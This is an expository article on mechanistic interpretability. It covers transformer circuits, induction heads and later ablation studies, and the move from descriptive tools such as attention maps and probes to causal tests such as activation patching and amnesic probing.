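# Reverse-engineering transformer circuits, and the move from descriptive to causal tests in interpretability

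## Transformers, features, circuits and kinds of causal evidence

Mechanistic interpretability studies the intermediate computations by which a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, which adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts text well, but nobody designs or writes down the computation those weights perform. Circuits research tries to recover that computation piece by piece. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Testing is necessary because a description can fit every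 observation of a network and still be wrong about how the network reaches its output.

### One prediction, step by step

Language models are usually decoder-only transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token.

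An embedding matrix first supplies a vector for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every later layer takes as input and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two additions:

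$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At position $i$ it computes a query vector, and at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling, go through a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is then a weighted sum over positions:

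$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

The weights $a_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, determine which positions the head reads from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and in what form. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. The entries after the nonlinear function are the neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

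At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In the example, the prediction depends only on the final vector at the position of "in", and only attention heads move information between positions. So one or more heads must carry something about the Colosseum to that position, or the prediction would be the same if the prompt were about the Louvre instead. We can't tell from the architecture alone which heads do this, in which layer, or whether they carry the landmark's name or a city that earlier layers have already looked up.

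Researchers often track the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for a chosen wrong token such as "Paris". The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the logit difference equals the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P(\text{Paris})}$$

Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the logits are a sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each layer and before the unembedding. The sum is exact when the last scale factor is fixed at its value from the run.) Each term is a component's direct contribution to the logits. It leaves out the component's effects through later components, so a head with a small term may still matter a great deal.

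### Features, circuits and the claims of "Zoom In"

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of neurons or of residual-stream coordinates). The architecture defines the heads and neurons, but the model's computation need not divide along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. The coordinates of the residual stream are even more arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

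A feature is a variable, such as whether the text is in Italian, that someone claims the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. Anyone can pick out a direction or a subgraph, so these claims need evidence that it has the stated role. Definitions differ in how much of that role they require. Ferrando and colleagues keep "feature" for properties of the input that a human can interpret, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to any subspace and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. For circuits, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets the strict condition that the subgraph must recreate the model's full input-output behaviour on its own.

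The research programme goes back to three claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group then at OpenAI.

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and one can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which one can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

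The group called the claims deliberately speculative. It likened them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Their evidence came from image models, chiefly the classifier InceptionV1. Their most detailed example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each with its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Images optimised to excite them show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. They respond to artificial curves at the expected angles, and as a picture rotates, neurons for successive orientations respond in turn. The other three arguments concern connections. The incoming weights implement a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. The later neurons that take input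 from the curve detectors are ones for which curves would be useful, such as detectors for circles and spirals. Finally, a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original.

That is a lot of evidence for one family of neurons, but most of it concerns what makes them fire. Only the argument from later layers concerns how the rest of the network uses their output, and it relies on reading weights. Olah and colleagues recognized that a stricter test of whether someone understands a circuit would be whether they can predict the effects of editing its weights. They also reported an obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suspected that the network saves space by spreading features over shared neurons, which they called superposition.

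"Zoom In" offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for universality, a couple of low-level features found in several image architectures. None of its three claims had support from language models yet. The next year, Elhage and colleagues extended the work to transformers, using models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

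Reading weights, observing what activates a neuron and editing a circuit provide different kinds of evidence. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) helps distinguish them by sorting causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest. Association concerns what we can infer from an observation, intervention concerns what happens if we change something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Information from one level can answer questions at that level or a lower one, but not a higher one. The Colosseum prompt gives an example of each level.

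Suppose a researcher runs a model on thousands of prompts about landmarks, records the residual stream at the landmark's position in a middle layer, and trains a classifier that correctly predicts the city from the recorded vectors. This is evidence of association, which shows that the city can be decoded at that point in the model, but not that the model's answer depends on it. It may be that no later component uses the information, or that the classifier relies on something correlated with the city, such as the country. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the general point that such a classifier can succeed on a representation that plays no causal part in the network's behaviour.

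In activation patching, a researcher might run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the vector at the landmark's position, and write it into a run on "The Colosseum is in" while the later layers compute as usual. If this lowers the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and similar swaps have similar effects over many pairs of landmarks, the researcher has interventional evidence that changing this vector changes the answer, for prompts and replacements like these. The vector might still hold only the landmark's identity, with the model looking up the city later. It could also be one of several places where a change has this effect.

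The counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that answered "Rome" to a prompt would have answered "Paris" with the Louvre vector in place. In medicine, experiments cannot settle questions of this form because, as Pearl notes, one cannot take patients who received a drug and run them again without it. With a language model, researchers can use the same tokens and weights to repeat the forward pass with one value changed. If the answer changes to "Paris", this establishes the vector's effect on that pass, but not yet on other prompts.

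Neural networks are an unusual object for causal inference. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost every system, data from a lower level of the hierarchy leave questions at higher levels undetermined. They add in a footnote that someone who knows the mechanisms can compute any causal answer directly. A transformer's mechanisms are known, in one sense. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the model down as a structural causal model, the formal object in Pearl's theory. The input tokens are the variables set from outside, the activations and logits are the variables inside, and the layers are the functions that link them. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant and recomputes everything after it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks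 with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and set the smallest variables exactly.

Researchers can test how a specified vector at a specified place in a model affects its output by rerunning the model with that vector inserted. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models nevertheless remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are compatible because interpretability researchers usually ask about changes that do not specify a vector, such as whether the model would still have said "Rome" if it had not recognised the landmark. To test this, they have to assume which part of the activation represents recognition and what the absence of recognition looks like, and that assumption is often what is in doubt.

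*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) describes the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection to Pearl's scheme, which is that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. This blurs the distinction between the upper two levels, intervention and counterfactuals. The objection has some merit here, since the same rerun of a deterministic model can be used for both. The most important distinction for circuits research is between the lower two levels, observing a model and changing something in it.

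### Necessity, sufficiency and use

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if keeping or restoring it alone preserves the behaviour. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits in which a component C depends on components A and B. If C requires both inputs, A is necessary, but restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour while B remains broken. If C requires only one of them, A is sufficient, but removing A has no effect because B's input is enough. Running only one of the two tests would therefore miss A in one of these circuits.

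Their third toy example shows how a sufficiency test can miss a necessary component. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score for "Prize". Removing either the head's output or the neuron's breaks this behaviour, so both are necessary. But when the model is given random words instead, restoring only the neuron's original value brings "Prize" back. The head looks unnecessary in this test because the neuron's original value already reflects what the head copied.

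Both properties also depend on the set of prompts and on what "removing" a component means, such as setting a value to zero or swapping in a value from another input. Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim, because it concerns what a given output would have been without the component. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, they recommend testing in both directions.

These definitions all bear on when researchers can say that a model uses a structure they have found inside it. Published work often makes this claim too quickly, or at least words it loosely. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the reported method supports, for instance when a paper says a model computes with information that has only been shown to be decodable. They blamed the field's unsettled vocabulary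 and did not call the findings unreliable.

The question is especially hard for rank findings, which are measured regularities in how many dimensions a model's weights, attention patterns or activations effectively occupy. For example, Elhage and colleagues noticed that in models with a wide residual stream, the token embeddings lie mostly in a small fraction of the available dimensions. Researchers can measure such a regularity without changing the running model, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the model computes with those few dimensions.

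## Reading circuits from the weights, and the case of induction heads

Every transformer has some low-rank structure because of its architecture. Elhage and colleagues showed this structure by rewriting attention heads in a form that researchers can study without running the model. The rewritten form also led them to the induction head, which is still the most studied circuit in language models.

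### Where a head reads from and what it copies

In an attention head's output, $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$, the matrix $W_V$ compresses each residual-stream vector into a short value vector, and $W_O$ expands the weighted sum of values back to full size. No nonlinear step separates the two, so one can multiply them into a single matrix. The same works for the matrices that produce the queries and keys, and so the attention scores $s_{ij}$ (leaving out the scaling):

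$$W_{OV} = W_V W_O, \qquad s_{ij} = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top = x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

The QK matrix determines where the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it reads there. Each is a product of two weight matrices, and the products are better defined than their factors. If we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse, the queries and keys change but the attention scores stay the same.

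Both products have low rank, meaning that their outputs span only a small number of independent directions. Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied have 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each OV matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but the head first compresses its input into a value vector of 64 numbers, so the matrix's rank is at most 64. The QK matrix has the same limit, because each score depends only on 64 query entries and 64 key entries. The follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest has a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions and heads of 128, so each head can carry at most 2.5% of the stream's dimensions from one position to another.

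These limits follow from the shapes of the matrices, so they hold both for the random weights before training and for the trained weights. A rank of 64 in such a head is therefore not evidence of anything the model has learned, though a rank well below 64 might be.

### Every path through a one-layer model

The simplest model with attention has one layer of heads and no MLP. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding. If we ignore layer normalisation, the logits are a sum over every route from an input token to the output:

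$$\text{logits}_i = t_i W_E W_U + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; t_j\, W_E W^h_{OV} W_U$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. The first term is the direct path from a token's embedding to the unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can only express which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head. The matrix $W_E W^h_{OV} W_U$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the effect of attending to one source token on one output token's logit. A second matrix, $W_E W^h_{QK} W_E^\top$, gives the attention score for each pair of current and source tokens.

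The two tables describe what the paper calls skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token jointly raise the probability of a third. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises "mind". Because the head stores these patterns in two separate tables, it makes predictable errors. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" has to raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well, since "in" and "at" affect only how much attention "keep" receives. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables, which is a success for the method because the errors would look inexplicable from the model's outputs alone.

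Many of the largest entries concern copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The group used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of entries. If the OV table has a positive eigenvalue, some weighted mixture of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix would have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, but 10 of the 12 heads in one model had mostly positive ones. The test can mislead, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues may still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

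### Composition and the induction mechanism

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use what first-layer heads have written to the residual stream. They can do this in three ways, because each head reads the stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In Q-composition and K-composition, an earlier head's output enters the later head's queries or keys and changes which positions the later head attends to. In V-composition, the output enters the values, and the two heads act like one combined head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are products of the originals. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, and they allow attention patterns that no first-layer head can produce.

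One can estimate composition from the weights by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix into the later head's QK or OV matrix and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. A large ratio means the later head reads the directions the earlier one writes to. In the two-layer model they analysed in detail, Elhage and colleagues first reported only one substantial link, K-composition between a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token and several second-layer heads. They later found that a software bug had distorted the measurement. The corrected version still showed this link, but it also showed more composition elsewhere. For example, two of the second-layer heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

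These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence of the form A B … A with B. For example, if a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, they predict "Dursley" as the next word (treating each word as one token).

1. At the position of "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one step back and writes a transformed copy of "Mrs" into the residual stream. That position now holds both its own token and the token before it, in different subspaces.
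2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its key matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at "Dursley" encodes "Mrs". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head's OV matrix copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

The part of the attention score that does the matching is

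$$t_i \left( W_E\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, (W^{\text{prev}}_{OV})^\top\, W_E^\top \right) t_{j-1}^\top$$

It compares the current token with the token before position $j$. For induction, the matrix in brackets must have large values where the two tokens are the same. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should also work on sequences that never occur in ordinary text.

Elhage and colleagues checked both halves of this account. In the weights, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in the matching term and in the OV matrix, as the mechanism requires. The group had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but this didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, since a large product can also have negative ones. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, and the heads attended to the expected positions.

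Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more demanding test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much this restored of the performance lost by ablating the head. Exact previous-token attention restored 99% for the first head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches restored about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The described mechanism therefore explains most of what the induction head's attention contributes in that model, but leaves about a quarter unexplained.

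Other models can produce the same behaviour on repeated text with a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and copies their position, and that the induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attend there.

### What the weights leave open

Analyzing a model's weights can support some conclusions that no set of test prompts could. In a one-layer attention-only model, for example, an attention score depends on the current token and the attended token, but not on the token before the attended one, so no setting of the weights can produce an induction head. The skip-trigram tables also cover every combination of tokens, including untested ones.

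Even in this case, reading the weights gives only a partial understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression, which has no mysterious parts but is too large to hold in mind. Single entries can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for some pattern only because another head already handles it.

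MLP layers are a larger obstacle. Path expansion multiplies matrices together, and the nonlinear function inside an MLP prevents this. One can still compute from the weights how tokens and heads feed into the first MLP layer's neurons, and how the last layer's neurons affect the logits, but not how one MLP layer affects a later one. Because MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and many heads interact with them, attention-only analysis covers less than the remaining third.

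Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. Before each layer, it subtracts the average of the residual-stream vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues can fold all of this into the neighbouring weights except the division, because the divisor depends on the input. The division rescales every path through that layer by the same factor, so the relative sizes of paths within a layer stay the same, but paths through different layers are hard to compare.

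The weights also do not determine which paths matter on real text. With 12 heads per layer, the expanded logits of a two-layer model have 13 × 13 = 169 terms, even with every attention pattern held fixed. In practice the patterns vary with the prompt, because the softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the other tokens. An OV matrix gives the effect of attending to a token, but not how often the head attends to it. To test whether V-composition mattered in their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues had to run the model with the relevant paths removed and the attention patterns held fixed, and they found that the loss changed little.

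### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens rather than by their weights. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying). They hypothesised that such heads, together with looser versions that match similar tokens, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers.

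Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training. They used "in-context learning" to mean the tendency of predictions to improve as the text goes on, and measured it as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and at the 50th. The term's other common meaning is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Their first argument is that induction heads form at the same time as models get better at using context. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer went through what they call a phase change. The gain from context rose from under 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4, induction heads appeared, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of this. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting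 the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted that "Dursley" would follow "Mrs" again. However, Olsson and colleagues pointed out a serious confound. The phase change might be when a model first learns to compose layers, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. In "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the one before it:

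$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trained number and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. This lets a head match on the preceding token without needing a previous-token head. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed strong in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that in-context learning in small models is limited by the ability to match on the preceding token. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the smeared-key models had only one or two layers.

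The strongest evidence came from ablating single heads in the small models. In attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues took the result only as suggesting that induction heads play a main role, because attention and MLP layers may also produce in-context learning together. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

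For large models they relied on examples and extrapolation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that met the strict copying definition and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another attended from a new line to earlier lines built on the same template, placing about 65% of its attention correctly. They also argued that the known mechanism would extend naturally to abstract features, and that the curves for small and large models looked alike. Unusually, they graded their own evidence, giving the strongest argument for each claim:

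| Models | Induction heads do some in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

### What later tests found

The claim that induction heads do most in-context learning in large models has not held up well for few-shot learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They identified the function vector heads by giving a model examples with shuffled answers, replacing one head's output with its average over correct examples of the task, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then ablated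 both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads. But induction scores and function vector scores are correlated, so the experiment had also removed some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as random ablation in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing induction heads still did a lot of damage.

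The results were different for the loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank with size. In the smallest models, neither ablation had more effect than ablating random heads. That fits poorly with the "strong" grade for small models with MLPs, but the two groups ablated heads differently. Much of the apparent disagreement about induction heads thus comes from using one name for two behaviours.

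*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this division. It compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses layers in a loop. In all three, ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. On running text, however, the damage from ablating induction heads grew with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually exceeded that from ablating function vector heads. A copying mechanism should behave this way, since a longer context holds more earlier sequences to match.

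Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training. Many function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which later fell, and no head made the reverse change. They conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) is relevant to both this conjecture and the argument from timing. Its training method leaves out the loss on any token that an induction circuit could predict, which removes most of the pressure to learn copying. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and went through no phase change, yet they could still learn tasks from context when the answer did not appear there. Such abilities therefore probably don't depend on strong induction heads forming first, but a weak form of the stepping-stone conjecture could still be true, since some induction heads did form.

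Other experiments test how induction heads work with the rest of the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. Ablating heads that carry information about this context lowered both the model's accuracy and the accuracy of the induction heads' attention. Ablating the same number of other heads lowered the model's accuracy much less. An induction head therefore sometimes needs more than a previous-token head to attend to the right token. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablating three induction heads improved performance on simple repetition tasks, while the model could compensate for the loss of some induction heads on tasks involving meaning.

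Most of this work selects heads by an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it on a sequence of $N$ tokens repeated once, as the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{induction score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{k = 1, \dots, N-1} \; a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

The score measures only attention, so a high value does not guarantee a large effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating each model's top head caused a significant drop on a copying task in three of the models, but a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other heads in those models do the same job. Ablating the MLP layer beside the head did at least as much damage as ablating the head itself.

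## Why attention maps, probes and feature descriptions were not enough

Descriptive measures such as the induction score do not by themselves show what a model's output depends on. Between 2019 and 2021, before most of the work on transformer circuits began, researchers showed the limits of attention maps, probes, and descriptions based on the examples that activate a component most strongly.

### Attention maps

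An attention map shows how much weight a model gives each input token, often as shading over the text. Many earlier language models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes a text token by token and produces a vector for each position. The attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, which determined the prediction. If such a model classified a film review as negative, heavy shading on "waste" didn't prove that the word was the reason, though it was easy to read the map that way.

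In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on several tasks, including text classification and question answering. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. They ranked the words of each text by both measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a recurrent network, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the difference arose because the recurrent network's vector at one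 word's position also holds information about other words.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the effect of changing a model's attention weights while holding everything else in the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction, even when the original weights had focused on a few words. The paper also describes a search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the attention moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed the same. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. Changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive in such notes.

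These experiments are interventions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to their design. The parameters that compute a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to one number, which many different weightings can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

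They proposed four tests of their own, with mixed results.

- They trained models with equal weights on every token. This cost almost nothing on news articles (an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.960 instead of 0.964) but more on diabetes (0.706 instead of 0.775). Where a model doesn't need attention, changing it can't tell us much about explanation.
- They retrained the same model from different random starting points. On some data the attention weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.
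- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. This worked, though the differences were smaller than those from the search on single texts.
- They used attention weights to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore carry real information about which words matter.

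Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that different attention maps can yield the same prediction, and that this is a problem for anyone who treats one map as the only true explanation. They thought a map could still offer a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a reader. Circuits research needs more than plausibility because it makes claims about how the model actually reached its output.

Both papers studied recurrent networks. In transformers, attention maps are most useful for showing where a particular head reads from, as with induction heads. But a transformer has many heads, its later layers also mix information across positions, and the map doesn't show what a head copies or whether later components use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a language model instructed not to use a certain word. Average attention to that word was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when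 it failed, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The averaged map doesn't indicate why the model sometimes fails, though averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

### Probes and the difference between decodable and used

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, without changing the model. The classifier that read the city from the landmark's vector in the Colosseum example was a probe. A linear probe multiplies the vector $h$ by one matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a softmax:

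$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Each row of $A$ is a direction in activation space that counts for or against one label. Probes work best for testing whether information is present in an easily readable form at some point in a model.

High accuracy can also mean that the probe learned the task from its own training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew the labels from the same 45 tags as the real task. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

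On ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%), but it could memorise more of the random ones (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity can also change the ranking of a model's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

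Others agreed that there was a problem but disputed control tasks as the remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the probe and the labels together, which penalises complicated probes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that control labels depend only on the word's identity, which the model's vectors usually contain, so success on a control task is partly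 due to the vectors.

Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy. Researchers can also adapt them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by learning position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

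Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses it by taking it away:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight matrix $W$, to predict a property from the model's vectors.
2. Multiply the vectors by a projection matrix $P$ for which $WP = 0$. This deletes the directions that the probe relied on.
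3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.

Deleting any directions could damage the model, whatever they contain, so the group also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its last step, to see whether losing that property explained the damage.

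They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words. In the version they used, the layer's vectors have 768 dimensions. In the first experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property |
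|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

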